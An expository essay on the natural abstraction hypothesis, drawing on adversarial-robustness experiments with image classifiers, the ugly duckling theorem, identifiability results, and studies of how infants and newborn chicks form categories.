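The shark analogy also supports the other side, because fast swimmers need that shape due to how water behaves, which is a fact about the world. One reader of Kulveit's essay similarly objects that every learner is under pressure to predict well and save resources. If those two pressures are enough to produce the same concepts, the natural abstraction hypothesis requires nothing more. The two views differ only if convergence also depends on something else, such as eyes, a particular architecture or human photographs.

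### A classifier that sees at several resolutions

Kulveit's main example of such an extra condition comes from adversarial examples, which are pictures altered so slightly that people barely notice, but enough to change a classifier's answer. The classifier might label a picture "toaster" when people still see an apple. Its labels matched people's on ordinary photographs, but its category of apples evidently had a different boundary.

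Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, suspected that part of the difference lies in how people see. A person sees an object as a stream of shifting and partly blurred images, while a classifier gets one sharp picture. So they had their classifier label each picture from four copies together, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across. They added noise to each copy, shifted it by up to three pixels, and slightly changed its contrast and colour.

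On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, their best model without special training against attacks still classified about 48% of pictures correctly under a standard set of attacks that could change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. Kulveit is more interested in what the successful attacks looked like. To turn a cloud into a mountain, the attack added a dark outline and reused the white of the cloud as snow. To turn an elephant into a dinosaur, it made the elephant green and gave it spikes. Kulveit concludes that networks given internet images converge on human-like visual concepts, but that this depends on a constraint that makes the network consistent across scales.

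The experiment doesn't isolate that constraint very well, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan also combined the predictions of the network's intermediate layers. They did this because an attack that makes the final layer classify a dog as a car often leaves earlier layers still classifying it as a dog. They report a large gain from the multiple resolutions alone, but the 48% reflects both changes. They also found that ordinary classifiers yield recognisable pictures if the attacker builds the alteration from coarse and fine components. Ordinary classifiers must therefore already contain much of what people recognise, and the attacker's search method makes the pictures somewhat more intelligible. All these classifiers were trained on human labels, so they can't show what a learner finds without labels.

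The method was also less robust than it first seemed. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reports attacks tailored to the method's structure, which cut its accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 48% to 1% with alterations of the same tiny size. This weakens the claim that one added constraint gives a network human categories, but it fits Kulveit's broader warning that two learners can agree on nearly every ordinary picture and still have different categories.

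Kulveit is mainly worried about concepts like "good". An AI model might agree with people about what is good in almost every case anyone has tried, then diverge once a powerful system optimises for the concept, as the classifier does with apples.

### The ugly duckling theorem

A more general argument is that no set of objects has a natural grouping until someone decides which properties matter. Satosi Watanabe formalized it in *Knowing and Guessing* (1969), in a result now called the ugly duckling theorem.

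A set contains two swans, A and B, and a duckling. A predicate is anything that is true or false of each object, such as "is white". Two predicates that are true of exactly the same objects count as one. Each predicate then defines a group, and three objects form 2^3 = 8 possible groups.

| Objects the predicate is true of | Shared by A and B | Shared by A and duckling | Shared by B and duckling |
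|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – |
| A | – | – | – |
| B | – | – | – |
| Duckling | – | – | – |
| A, B | yes | – | – |
| A, duckling | – | yes | – |
| B, duckling | – | – | yes |
| A, B, duckling | yes | yes | yes |

Each pair shares exactly two predicates, so the swans have no more in common with each other than either has with the duckling. With n objects, every pair shares 2^(n−2) predicates, so any two of ten objects share 256.

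To say that "is swan A or the duckling" isn't a real property is to give some predicates more weight than others, which is what Watanabe says a learner must do. A cleverer way of counting doesn't remove the need for weights, because swapping swan B with the duckling throughout the table gives the same eight groups. Any score that depends only on the complete list must therefore be the same for every pair.

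Real learners never start from the complete list of predicates. Two swans reflect similar light into an eye or a camera, so some predicates have an advantage before learning begins. The theorem does not settle whether that advantage comes from the world, because swans really resemble each other in thousands of measurable ways, or from the learner, because it can detect light.

### Many descriptions of the same data

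Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) that, without further assumptions, a learner can't find the right properties by looking for the independent factors that generated its data.

Suppose a program draws discs that vary in size, z₁, and brightness, z₂. The two vary independently, and each follows a standard bell curve around an average of 0. Now define two new factors:

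u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

A disc one unit larger and one unit brighter than average has z = (1, 1) and u = (1.41, 0). The factors in u are also independent and follow the same bell curves as size and brightness. A learner that describes discs by u can therefore predict exactly the same discs, equally often, as one that uses size and brightness, so no number of discs will show which description is right.

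The resulting categories differ, however. One learner might divide the discs into large and small at z₁ = 0, and the other might divide them at u₁ = 0. They would disagree about a quarter of all discs. The formula above rotates the factors by 45 degrees, but any other angle would also preserve the data, so there are infinitely many alternatives.

Locatello and colleagues proved the general case, that two or more independent factors with a probability density can be remixed in infinitely many ways so that every new factor depends on every old one, without changing the observations. They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. The random seed and training settings often mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to identify the models that had recovered the true factors without using labels.

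The theorem gives less reason to doubt that a learner will find "dog" than that it will find "size". If the discs came in two well-separated groups, turning the axes would leave the groups separate. A change breaks up a cluster only if it stretches some distances more than others. A reader of Kulveit's essay gives colour as an example. In RGB, which records amounts of red, green and blue, the greys (128, 126, 126) and (126, 126, 128) are close neighbours. In HSL, which records hue, saturation and lightness, their hues are 0 and 240 degrees. Whether two colours are grouped together can therefore depend on the system used to describe them.

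### Replies from information theory and from data

Another reader replies that natural-abstraction research defines concepts through information and so doesn't need to choose axes. The reply is partly right. Mutual information measures how many bits of information one observation gives about another, and re-encoding each observation without loss doesn't change it. An animal's head gives as much information about its hindquarters in HSL as in RGB. The conditions for a natural latent also depend on quantities like this, so the choice of colour system doesn't affect whether they hold.

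But the learner still has to divide what it observes into parts. Suppose two independent quantities, which share no information, have variances of 4 and 1. If you describe the same data by their sum and difference, as with the discs, the two new quantities have a correlation of 0.6 and share 0.32 bits. So there is a correlation for a latent to explain only under the second division. Wentworth gets a division from an assumption about learners, that they share a sense of what is near in space and time. The assumption is modest, and brains and most image networks roughly meet it.

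Defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis can also argue that enough data will outweigh any starting bias. Suppose a learner starts out believing that the wrong set of categories is 1,000 times more likely than the right one, and each observation is twice as probable under the right set. After ten observations the odds are about even, and after twenty they favour the right set by about 1,000 to 1.

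This works only if the two sets of categories predict different observations. Each disc is equally probable under u and under size and brightness, so a learner that starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of u will keep those odds however many discs it sees. A different kind of data might help. If someone changed the brightness of the lamp and left the discs alone, a learner that can assume the world usually changes one factor at a time should expect only one of its factors to change.

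### What it takes to recover the hidden factors

Researchers who study identifiability look for assumptions that let the data determine the hidden factors. Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, review several. If concepts combine linearly, a learner can recover them up to a linear transformation, so a recovered factor may still mix size with brightness. Other results show that a learner can recover separate objects from an image if no object hides another, or if each contributes to the picture independently.

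Zheng and colleagues assume that hidden concepts generate each picture through a smooth, reversible process, that the concepts are independent once the class is known, and that the learner is given each picture's class. The classes must also be diverse enough that, for every concept, some class has it and a group of comparison classes lacks it but includes every other concept that varies between classes. They make no assumption about the type of concept or the shape of the relationships.

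For example, suppose sharks are sleek predators and turtles have shells. With only these two classes, a learner can't separate "predator" from "sleek body", since sharks have both and turtles have neither. If you add a sleek fish that eats plants, the fish and the turtle together have every feature except "predator", so the learner can isolate that concept. Zheng and colleagues prove that, with enough such comparisons, a learner can recover each concept, although it may number the concepts in a different order and measure each on its own scale. If some concepts lack these comparisons, the learner can still recover others.

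This answers Locatello's theorem by adding information that Locatello's learner didn't have. Somebody must say which pictures show sharks, so it isn't unsupervised learning.

Pairs of views can play a similar role without class labels. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen et al., 2021) shows that, under its assumptions, contrastive learning recovers whatever stays the same between two views of an image and separates it from what changes. It recovers the stable part as a single block, without dividing it into concepts. What stays the same depends on what produces the second view. SimCLR's designers decided this when they chose the alterations. An infant gets its second view when the dog turns round or the light changes, so the infant's surroundings do more to determine what stays the same.

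### Why "dog" and not "three-legged grey dog"?

Even with agreed features, a learner has to choose among an enormous number of groups. Ten dogs can be formed into 1,013 different groups of two or more. The members of each group share everything that all ten dogs share, and often something else. If three of the dogs are grey and have three legs, then "three-legged grey dog" describes all three, and you can get that description by looking at any one of them. Within that group, the description meets the conditions for a natural latent about as well as "dog" does. No learner could store a category for every group, so something must explain why learners form "dog" and ignore nearly all the others.

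The best answer is that membership in most of these groups doesn't help predict any other traits. Knowing that a dog has three legs, for example, doesn't help predict its colour. If 20% of all dogs are grey, about 20% of three-legged dogs are too. A learner that already has "dog", "grey" and "three-legged" therefore gains nothing by also storing "grey three-legged dog". Knowing that a dog is a Labrador, however, does help predict other traits, such as coat and temperament.

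The coherence formula from Saxe and colleagues gives a similar answer. Suppose five of 1,000 items are three-legged grey dogs, and count only the two features that set them apart from other dogs. If all five have both features, and 10% of other items have each, the signal-to-noise ratio is 9. With 1,600 features, the coherence is 9 × (5 × 2)/√(1,000 × 1,600), or 0.07, far below the threshold of 1.

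Requiring a category to support extra predictions rules out most arbitrary groups, but it doesn't determine how general the categories should be. "Animal", "dog" and "labrador" all meet the requirement, so a learner with enough memory has reason to form all of them, while one with little memory should form only the ones that support the predictions it needs. Those needs depend on what the learner does. For example, a vet who fits artificial legs has a use for the category of three-legged dogs.

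### Learners with different goals

Harwood (2024), in *Abstractions are not Natural*, argues that when learners share abstractions, it is almost entirely because the learners are similar. Harwood says the learners need similar senses, since a system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept of blue. They also need similar surroundings, goals, and limits on memory and computation.

A small game illustrates the last two. A player moves a cursor around a 6-by-6 grid of pixels, each black or white at random, and can flip them. One player scores a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. With unlimited memory, it could store a separate rule for each of the 36 pixels and would need no categories. If training favours short programs, Harwood expects it to form the categories "top half" and "bottom half". A second player, with the same grid and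 limits, scores points for white pixels on the outer rim and black pixels in the 4-by-4 centre. It should form the categories "rim" and "centre" instead.

The two sets of categories are unrelated. Each half contains ten rim pixels and eight central ones, so knowing which half a pixel is in doesn't help you predict whether it is on the rim. You don't need to train a network to accept that goals can create categories.

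But this happens easily in the game because its pixels are random. No pixel helps predict another, so the players have no structure to find, and all their categories have to come from the scoring rules. A dog's features, by contrast, occur together whatever the observer wants from the dog. According to one reply to Harwood, if both players shared a board, each would also need the other's categories to predict the other's moves. If other learners have goals, then those goals are also part of the world a learner has to predict.

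Chairs are a better everyday example. A commenter on *A Test Suite for Concepts* points out that stools, office chairs and airplane seats differ a lot physically but belong together because one person can sit on each. A learner with no need to sit might never group them. So the argument from goals is much stronger for artefacts than for animals. If the argument is right, unsupervised learners should match human categories better for animals than for furniture.

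Harwood complains more broadly that defenders of the hypothesis accept all such exceptions without counting them as evidence against it. Once the hypothesis applies only to learners with similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals, it comes close to the claim that identical systems form identical concepts.

### What would count against each view

A defender who replied to Harwood would require fewer of those conditions. The learners must live in mostly the same environment, but learners who are capable enough can have different senses. People can't see infrared or radio waves, yet they came to use both concepts as their capabilities grew. Another reply mentions that deafblind people who follow speech by touching the speaker's face can use the same concepts as everyone else. This is good evidence that no particular sense is essential, although these learners still have human brains and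 human teachers.

The first defender also says the hypothesis would be refuted if systems with different limits or goals failed to converge in the same environment, provided that the environment rewards general-purpose capability and the systems have achieved it. A weaker or narrower learner may have only some of the natural abstractions. This makes the hypothesis hard to test on infants or today's image models, because if one of them lacks a human category, a defender can say it isn't capable enough yet. Until someone states how capable a learner must be, a missing category should still count somewhat against the hypothesis.

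The prediction that abstractions are discrete is easier to test, because the defender applies it even to weak learners. Researchers could change a network's training gradually and track the boundary of its dog category. It would be evidence for a discrete set if the boundary stayed in place and then jumped, and evidence against one if it moved smoothly through many slightly different categories, all equally useful to the network.

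Harwood asks the defenders for an abstraction that survives changes in senses, limits and goals, and suggests that for any proposed abstraction one could build a system that lacks it. That is surely true but proves little, since one can always build a learner too crude to have a category for dogs. Harwood also reports a more useful proposal from a colleague, Alex, to measure how far a learner's goals must change before its abstractions change much. If small changes barely affected the abstractions and only enormous ones replaced them, it would be reasonable to call the abstractions natural.

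Kulveit's hypothesis implies a similar test. Agreement should weaken as researchers change the architecture, training task or data, and weaken further under adversarial search. If a category kept the same boundary throughout, shared conditions would explain much less of the agreement. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, from the natural-latents side, also accepts that learners with different senses, experience and goals form different concepts, and it treats the hope that nearly all learners will share some concepts as an empirical claim. Infants can help test that claim because they differ from image networks in their bodies, experience and way of learning.

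## Which categories infants form before they speak

Most evidence about early categories comes from how long infants look at pictures. In a classic 1993 study by Quinn, Eimas and Rosenkrantz, three- to four-month-olds looked longer at dogs after seeing a series of cats. But infants who first saw twelve dogs showed no preference between a new dog and a cat.

The usual checks ruled out a general preference for dogs and an inability to tell the individual animals apart. After a series of either cats or dogs, infants looked longer at a bird. They seemed to have formed a category of cats that excluded dogs, and a category of dogs that included cats. Adults have no such category of dogs, so the infants grouped animals somewhat differently from adults.

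### Inside a looking experiment

Mareschal, Quinn and French (2000), in *A Connectionist Account of Asymmetric Category Learning in Early Infancy*, tested whether the asymmetry would persist if infants saw both animals. Their results cover 48 infants with an average age of 103 days and exclude nine others, mostly because of fussing. The researchers cut the animals out of 36 photographs from a guide to cats and a guide to dogs, and mounted each one on white card.

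Each infant lay back on a parent's lap, facing a box that held two pictures. Half the infants saw eight cats and four dogs, and half saw eight dogs and four cats, in six pairs shown for 15 seconds each. Each infant then saw a new cat beside a new dog in two ten-second tests. An experimenter watched through a peephole and used two stopwatches to time how long each picture's reflection lay over the infant's pupil. The experimenter didn't know which pictures the infant had already seen.

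Infants who had seen mostly cats spent 58.3% of their looking time on the new dog. Those who had seen mostly dogs spent 47.7% on the new cat, which is not reliably different from chance. The asymmetry therefore remained, but infants varied so much that the 95% confidence interval for the 58.3% runs from about 50.1%, barely above chance, to 66.5%. If the true preference is 58.3%, a repeat with 24 infants would reach significance only about half the time.

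Infants may also look longer at the dog without having formed a category. They may prefer it to a new cat because it is less like the earlier pictures. An infant with a smooth sense of similarity and no category boundaries would show the same preference. *Speech Facilitates the Categorization of Motions in 9-Month-Old Infants* proposes a stricter test, which compares a new member of the category with one the infant has already seen. If infants find both equally familiar, they are treating the members as equivalent.

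The experimenters in 1993 had also sorted the pictures before showing them to the infants. They gave no labels, but an infant who sees twelve cats in a row doesn't have to discover that cats belong together. The mixed series is closer to unsupervised learning, and its results are less impressive. An infant who had divided that series into cats and dogs should have found both test animals familiar, but the infants who saw eight cats and four dogs still treated a new dog as the more novel of the two.

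Small changes in procedure can matter too. In *Does Human Touch Facilitate Object Categorization in 6-to-9-Month-Old Infants?*, infants saw eight pictures from one category, such as dinosaurs, and then a new dinosaur beside a fish. When nobody touched them as they looked, the infants showed no sign of having formed a category, even though they were older than those in the cat and dog studies.

### The asymmetry in a small network

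Mareschal and colleagues explain the asymmetry with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrower middle layer. Theirs had ten input units, eight middle units and ten output units. The inputs were ten measurements of each photographed animal, such as ear length, nose width and leg length, scaled from 0 to 1. The network received no labels.

The network's error on an animal, the sum of the squared differences between input and output, stood in for looking time. The idea is that an infant keeps looking at a picture and adjusting an internal representation of it until the two match. An unfamiliar kind of animal needs more adjustment, so the infant looks longer.

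The researchers trained 50 networks in each condition, giving them twelve animals two at a time. To make sure that dogs weren't simply harder to learn, they also ran a version in which training on each pair normally continued until the network reproduced it to a set accuracy. These are the average errors from that version:

| Training pictures | Error on a new cat | Error on a new dog |
|---|---|---|
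| 12 cats | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| 12 dogs | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 8 cats, 4 dogs | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| 8 dogs, 4 cats | 0.39 | 0.38 |

After exposure to cats, a new dog raises the model's error by 0.19, while a new cat raises it by only 0.06 after exposure to dogs. The researchers used the mixed conditions to predict how 48 infants would behave in an experiment, and the prediction was correct.

The cause is how much the measurements vary within each category. Nose width averages 0.53 for the dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.20, and 0.24 for the cats, with a standard deviation of 0.07. The average cat is 1.45 dog standard deviations below the average dog, which is within the normal range for dogs, but the average dog is more than four cat standard deviations above the average cat. If an animal counts as a possible member of a category when all ten of its measurements fall within two standard deviations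 of that category's averages, nine of the 18 cats are possible dogs and only two of the 18 dogs are possible cats.

The asymmetry appears because the cats' range of measurements lies mostly inside the dogs'. Dogs' greater variety wouldn't produce it alone. If cats' measurements ran from 0 to 0.25 and dogs' from 0.5 to 1, a network that had learned either animal would make large errors on the other. *The role of bottom up processing in perceptual categorization* (French, 2004) tested the range explanation by using pictures in which the dogs' range lay inside the cats', and the infants' asymmetry reversed.

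This is strong evidence that infants built these categories from the pictures they were shown. If they had already had a category of dogs, a different selection of pictures shouldn't have reversed the asymmetry. *Asymmetric interference in 3 to 4 month olds sequential category learning* mentions similar asymmetries with other sets of pictures, and describes categorisation in such networks as a by-product of storing their inputs.

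The network is less convincing as a model of how young infants see. Mermillod (2013) argues that it fits older infants better than the three- to four-month-olds it was meant to explain. Like the iris clusterings, the network relied on measurements that people had chosen.

Young infants may also miss much of the structure that makes a category useful. Westermann and Mareschal describe an experiment in which Younger and Cohen showed infants drawings of two imaginary animals, each with its own body, tail and feet. The infants then saw a hybrid with one animal's body and feet and the other's tail. Four-month-olds didn't look at the hybrid any longer than at an animal they had already seen, while seven-month-olds looked at it as long as at a completely new one. If categories come from features that occur together in the world, a learner has to notice those combinations, and the four-month-olds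 apparently didn't.

### Looking without familiarisation

Researchers can avoid teaching infants a category during the experiment by leaving out the familiarisation phase. Spriet, Abassi and colleagues (2022) did this in *Visual object categorization in infancy* with 24 infants aged 4 months, 24 aged 10 months and 25 aged 19 months. Each infant saw 36 pairs of pictures, each pair for five seconds, while an eye tracker recorded where the infant looked. The pictures came from eight categories: faces and bodies of humans and of other animals, and natural and artificial things that are large or small in real life.

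The researchers assumed that infants would divide their looking time more evenly between two things that seem alike. If an infant looks at a parrot for 3 seconds and a hammer for 1, the dissimilarity is (3 − 1)/(3 + 1), or 0.5. If it looks at a parrot for 2.1 seconds and a camel for 1.9, the dissimilarity is 0.05. The researchers put these numbers in a table for each infant and used representational similarity analysis to compare it with a combination of six category divisions that adults' visual cortex reflects, with the visual features of the pictures, and with brain scans of 15 adults who saw the same pictures.

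The table below gives average correlations, with an asterisk on those that were statistically significant.

| Compared with | 4 months | 10 months | 19 months | 4 months, pictures of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult category divisions | 0.05 | 0.13* | 0.25* | 0.10* |
| Size of the picture | 0.32* | 0.07 | −0.03 | – |
| Elongation | −0.32* | −0.04 | −0.01 | −0.15* |
| Compactness | 0.21* | 0.05 | −0.07 | 0.27* |

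At four months, infants looked longer at the more salient picture, the one that was larger, less elongated and more compact. By 10 months these features no longer predicted looking, and of the six divisions, only animacy did. By 19 months infants also distinguished humans from other animals, and several of the eight categories were individually distinct, including human bodies, animal faces and small natural objects.

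The last column comes from a second experiment with 24 new four-month-olds, in which every object covered the same number of pixels. Their looking followed animacy, even after the researchers controlled for elongation and compactness. So four-month-olds could already distinguish animate from inanimate things, but differences in size had hidden this in the first experiment. What changes by 10 months is mainly what infants pay attention to. In the first experiment, the effect of animacy didn't differ significantly between 4 and 10 months, which also suggests a gradual change.

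On this measure, a preference can look like a category. An infant who simply finds animals more interesting will divide its time unevenly between an animal and a hammer, and evenly between two animals. Ten-month-olds did look longer at animate things, for an average of 2.04 seconds compared with 1.60 for inanimate things. Spriet and colleagues reply that their method could detect a category without a shared preference, but they found both at every age when infants categorised. A preference for faces might explain some of the result at four months, when a division between faces and everything else fell just short of significance.

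The match with adult brains is also consistent with purely visual categories. At 19 months it was strongest in early visual cortex, which responds mainly to simple features such as edges. The infants may have been using visual properties that the researchers' four measures (the three above and colour) didn't capture. The researchers excluded 50 infants, including 25 of the 49 in the second experiment, though the results held when they used looser criteria.

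None of the eight categories was a basic-level one such as dog, so the finer categories at 19 months aren't evidence that infants find the categories people usually name. By that age children also know many words, and Spriet and colleagues suggest that naming may help shape the later categories.

### Does the broad level come first?

In the theory of Saxe and colleagues, a network learns broad distinctions before fine ones because the broad ones account for more of the data. Infants sometimes follow this order, depending on the task.

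| Age | Task | Broad distinction | Narrower distinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Looking at pictures | Mammals and furniture: yes | Cats and other mammals: no |
| 3–4 months | Looking at pictures | Furniture and vehicles: no | Horses and zebras, tables and chairs: yes |
| 7–11 months | Handling toys | Animals and vehicles: yes | Dogs and rabbits: no |
| 18 months | Touching toys | Animals and vehicles: yes | Dogs and horses: no |

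Quinn and Johnson tested the two-month-olds in a study that Alessandroni and Rodríguez describe. After seeing a series of cats, one group looked no longer at a rabbit, an elephant or a dog than at a new cat. After seeing a series of different mammals, another group looked longer at furniture than at a new mammal. In *Perceptual and Conceptual Processes in Infancy* (2000), the psychologist Jean Mandler is cautious about this result because mammals have faces and furniture doesn't, so one conspicuous feature is enough to separate them. Mammals are also a much narrower group than animals, which include fish and worms.

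At three months the order is reversed. Mandler reports that Behl-Chadha found that infants formed a category of tables that excluded chairs and couches, but found no evidence that they formed one of furniture that excluded vehicles. Behl-Chadha also found that they formed a category of four-legged mammals that excluded birds and cars, but only after longer familiarisation. We would expect the difference between tables and furniture if infants group pictures by appearance, because pictures of tables resemble one another much more than pictures of furniture do.

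In the handling task, infants are given one toy at a time, and researchers measure only how long they actively examine it. Mandler and McDonough found that infants separated animals from vehicles between 7 and 11 months. From 9 months they separated birds from aeroplanes, even though all the models had outstretched wings. They didn't fully separate dogs from cats until 11 months, although much younger infants do so with photographs. Vehicles were an exception to the pattern of forming broad categories first, since infants did distinguish different kinds of vehicle. Mandler suggests this may be because infants in Southern California spend so much time in cars.

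Sequential touching works with somewhat older children. In *Biological Motion Primes the Animate/Inanimate Distinction in Infancy* (Poulin-Dubois, Crivello and Wright, 2015), an experimenter puts four toy animals and four toy vehicles on a tray and lets the infant play for two minutes. A run is a series of consecutive touches within one category. An infant who touches pig, lion, duck, car, boat and dolphin makes six touches in three runs, for a mean run length of 2. The mean expected by chance is 1.75. Four of the seven other toys always belong to the other category, so a child who moves between toys at random ends a run with probability 4/7 at each move, which makes the average run 7/4 touches long.

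Mandler and Bauer used this task at 16 months and found that children separated dogs from cars but not cars from trucks. Dog and car are basic-level categories, but a child can tell them apart using only the broader distinction between animals and vehicles. At 18 months children didn't separate dogs from horses, but distinctions this fine appeared by 30 months. Bornstein and Arterberry later tested four levels of category between 12 and 30 months. Children grouped animals reliably by 18 months, but 12-month-olds showed only a trend toward doing so.

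Infants who fail the touching task at 12 months may still have the category. Before the task, Poulin-Dubois and colleagues showed one group of 12-month-olds 11 dots moving like a walking person, and another group dots moving at random. With animals and vehicles, mean run length was 2.02 after the walker and 1.57 after the random dots. The walker made no difference with furniture and vehicles. Seeing something move like a living thing apparently made infants more likely to use a distinction they could already make. However, the run length of 2.02 was above chance only on a one-tailed test.

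Small studies make it hard to determine the ages at which categories appear. Taniguchi, Tanabe-Ishibashi and Itakura (2020), in *The Categorization of Objects With Uniform Texture at Superordinate and Living/Non-living Levels*, gave infants 3D-printed objects that differed in shape but not in texture. At 7 months, infants separated the global categories and also separated living from non-living things. At 10 months they clearly separated only the global categories, and at other ages, including 4 and 5 months, they separated neither. The study had 32 infants spread over eight months of age, so these differences between ages could easily be due to chance.

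Of the 281 studies in Alessandroni and Rodríguez's review, 269 had samples or groups of 30 children or fewer, and only nine followed the same children as they grew. Most claims about the order in which categories form therefore rest on comparisons between different children, and often between different tasks. The claim that infants form global categories before basic ones holds fairly well for toys and in one study of two-month-olds, but it isn't a general law of infant categorisation.

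### What things look like and what they do

Mandler proposes that infants have two kinds of category, which would explain why a seven-month-old ignores a difference between toys that a three-month-old notices in photographs. Perceptual categories are based on what things look like, and they form automatically as infants look. Conceptual categories represent kinds of things, based on what those things do. For example, an animal starts moving by itself and responds to other things. That description fits nearly every animal, so the earliest concepts are broad. Looking at pictures may require only perceptual categories, but handling toys is more likely to draw on concepts.

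The traditional view is that infants form categories through one process, which starts with appearance. They learn what dogs look like, for example, then attach barking and running to that category, and later extend what they know to other animals. Supporters of this view, including Quinn and Eimas, consider a separate conceptual process unnecessary.

Mandler replies that explanations based on appearance have to rely on different features in different experiments. Infants would have to use shape to separate horses from zebras but ignore it to separate birds from aeroplanes. Texture or curved outlines might separate animals from vehicles, but they don't easily explain how infants separate furniture from vehicles. Even if they did, these features would give infants no reason to expect animals to drink.

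Imitation tests this kind of expectation. An experimenter gives a toy dog a drink, then hands the child other toys. Westermann and Mareschal report that 14-month-olds extend such actions to other members of the same broad category, such as a cat, but not to vehicles. Mandler and McDonough (2000), in *Advancing downward to the basic level*, showed children how to wash toy dishes in a sink, and 14-month-olds then also washed them in a bathtub. These children used a broad category to decide what to do, which is much better evidence of a concept than longer looking times. But 14-month-olds have watched many animals drink and heard many of their names. Mandler suspects that conceptual processing begins near birth, but acknowledges that nobody has a method for testing this.

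Westermann and Mareschal offer a compromise, modeled as two linked autoencoders, one that learns fast and one that learns slowly. The fast one represents memories formed during an experiment, and its error predicts looking times. The slow one represents knowledge built up over months, which guides handling and touching. The slow network separated broad categories first and narrower ones later. It also helped the fast network learn pictures related to what the slow network had already learned, which would explain why having a cat or dog at home affects an infant's results. On this account, infants bring some categories to the laboratory and form others there, and each experimental method measures a different mixture of the two.

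This account needs no separate conceptual process to explain why the tasks give different results, and it is probably enough for the looking results from the first six months. It is less useful for explaining why a child would give a drink to a toy cat, because the original model learned only from appearance. By seven months infants connect eyes and fur with the way animals move, so appearance alone is unlikely to fully explain their categories from about that age.

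### Categories without names at 12 months

The categories infants know affect what they remember about an object. Kibbe and Stahl (2023) describe an experiment in which six-month-olds saw a striped ball disappear from view. They looked longer if a human face appeared in its place, but not if a ball with different colours and pattern did. They seemed to remember that the object was a ball without remembering which one.

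Infants begin to understand a few common nouns at around this age, so those words might explain the categories they form. In *Nonverbal category knowledge limits the amount of information encoded in object representations*, Pomiechowska and Gliga (2021) tested whether they do in 12-month-olds, using EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Infants watched a screen hide an object for about a second and then reveal the same object, another of the same kind, or one of a different kind. The researchers measured a brain response that grows when something catches an infant's attention.

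Infants tested with familiar objects, such as balls, ducks and shoes, responded when a duck became a shoe but not when one duck became another. A different group, tested with unfamiliar objects such as staplers and guitars, responded to both kinds of change. Most of the infants tested with familiar objects knew the objects' names, so these results didn't yet rule out an effect of language.

In a second experiment, infants watched two minutes of video in which a woman sorted pictures onto two shelves, for instance guitars on one and staplers on the other. She said "Look at this!" but never named anything. These infants then stopped responding when one guitar replaced another. A control group that had watched her place the same pictures in mixed groups still responded to every change.

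Each group had only 12 infants, and the researchers excluded 41 others across the two experiments, but the effect was large. When an object changed into another of its kind, the control group's response exceeded its response to no change by 2.75 to 6.09 microvolts (95% confidence interval). For the infants who had seen the sorting, the interval for this difference was −1.88 to 1.97 microvolts. Infants evidently don't need a name for a category to filter what they remember.

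The woman used no labels, but she showed the infants which pictures belonged together by sorting them, so this wasn't unsupervised learning. The control group saw the same guitars and staplers without that help and showed no sign of forming the categories. But they had only two minutes, and the mixed shelves may have led them to think that the difference between a guitar and a stapler didn't matter. A better test would show infants the pictures one at a time in random order, over several days, and check whether they stop responding when one guitar replaces another.

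## Are infant categories inborn or learned?

A 12-month-old who treats two shoes as the same kind of thing has had a year to learn about shoes, but a two-month-old has had far less time, so its categories may be inborn. If evolution supplied them, infants would agree with adults because both inherited the same categories, and studying infants would tell us little about what a learner can discover without labels in one lifetime.

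If infant categories are inborn, their resemblance to those of image models would still need explaining. Evolution also fits animals to the world, so it might have produced the distinction between animals and other things for the same reason that network training does. But evolution did so over millions of years by selecting for survival, so this wouldn't support Wentworth and Lorell's claim that a child finds clusters by watching the world.

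### Knowledge at birth

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke developed the best-known theory of inborn knowledge, called core knowledge. *Are prime numbers special?* summarises it as the view that animals are born with several evolutionarily ancient systems, each handling one basic kind of knowledge. One such system would keep track of objects.

In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) trace the dispute to different assumptions about newborns' visual experience. Nativists, who believe in inborn knowledge, think this experience is too sparse and noisy to learn much from, while empiricists think its rich structure in space and time makes it good for learning.

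Newborns already have preferences. According to *Innate sensitivity to face-to-face biological motion*, they quickly notice face-like patterns and prefer things that start moving by themselves or move the way animals do. *Face detection mechanisms* reports that babies one to four days old had a distinct brain response to face-like patterns, and that this response seemed to come partly from the cortex.

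Even a baby that young has already learned something. *Face perception and processing in early infancy* reports that babies recognise their mother's face within hours of birth, and argues that newborns process faces the same way as any other visual object. Researchers cannot keep a human baby from learning in order to test what is inborn. *When shapes are more than shapes* points out that they can do this with chicks, because chicks can stay in darkness until the test and can walk and choose soon after hatching.

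In *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005) hatched chicks in the dark, then showed them animations made only of points of light, placed as if on the body and limbs of a moving animal. The first time they saw anything, the chicks tended to approach the points that moved like an animal. *The Evolution of Social Orienting* reports that chicks show no preference between a walking hen and a walking cat, and that they also approach a stuffed duck or polecat.

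This is the clearest evidence that evolution can supply something like the animacy distinction without visual experience. But the chicks' version is much cruder than the human one. Vallortigara and colleagues think it directs a young bird towards things that move semi-rigidly, as vertebrates do, so that the bird can then learn what they look like. Because such a detector relies on movement, it would miss a sleeping cat or a photograph of a crab.

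An inborn preference could still help infants learn categories. An infant who keeps looking at whatever moves like an animal will see many animals, all distinguished from other things by their movement. The infant would then learn what animals look like from experience, but with an evolved cue about which things belong together. Image models trained on photographs don't have this cue.

### Chicks raised with one object

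In controlled rearing, researchers decide everything an animal sees from birth. Pandey and colleagues draw on an experiment with 35 chicks, each of which spent its first week in a chamber where the only object was a shape on a screen, turning back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, this familiar object appeared on one wall and an unfamiliar object on the opposite wall. The chicks spent more time near the familiar object, even when they saw it from one of 11 new ranges of angles. This held even when the new view differed more, pixel by pixel, from the training views than the unfamiliar object did.

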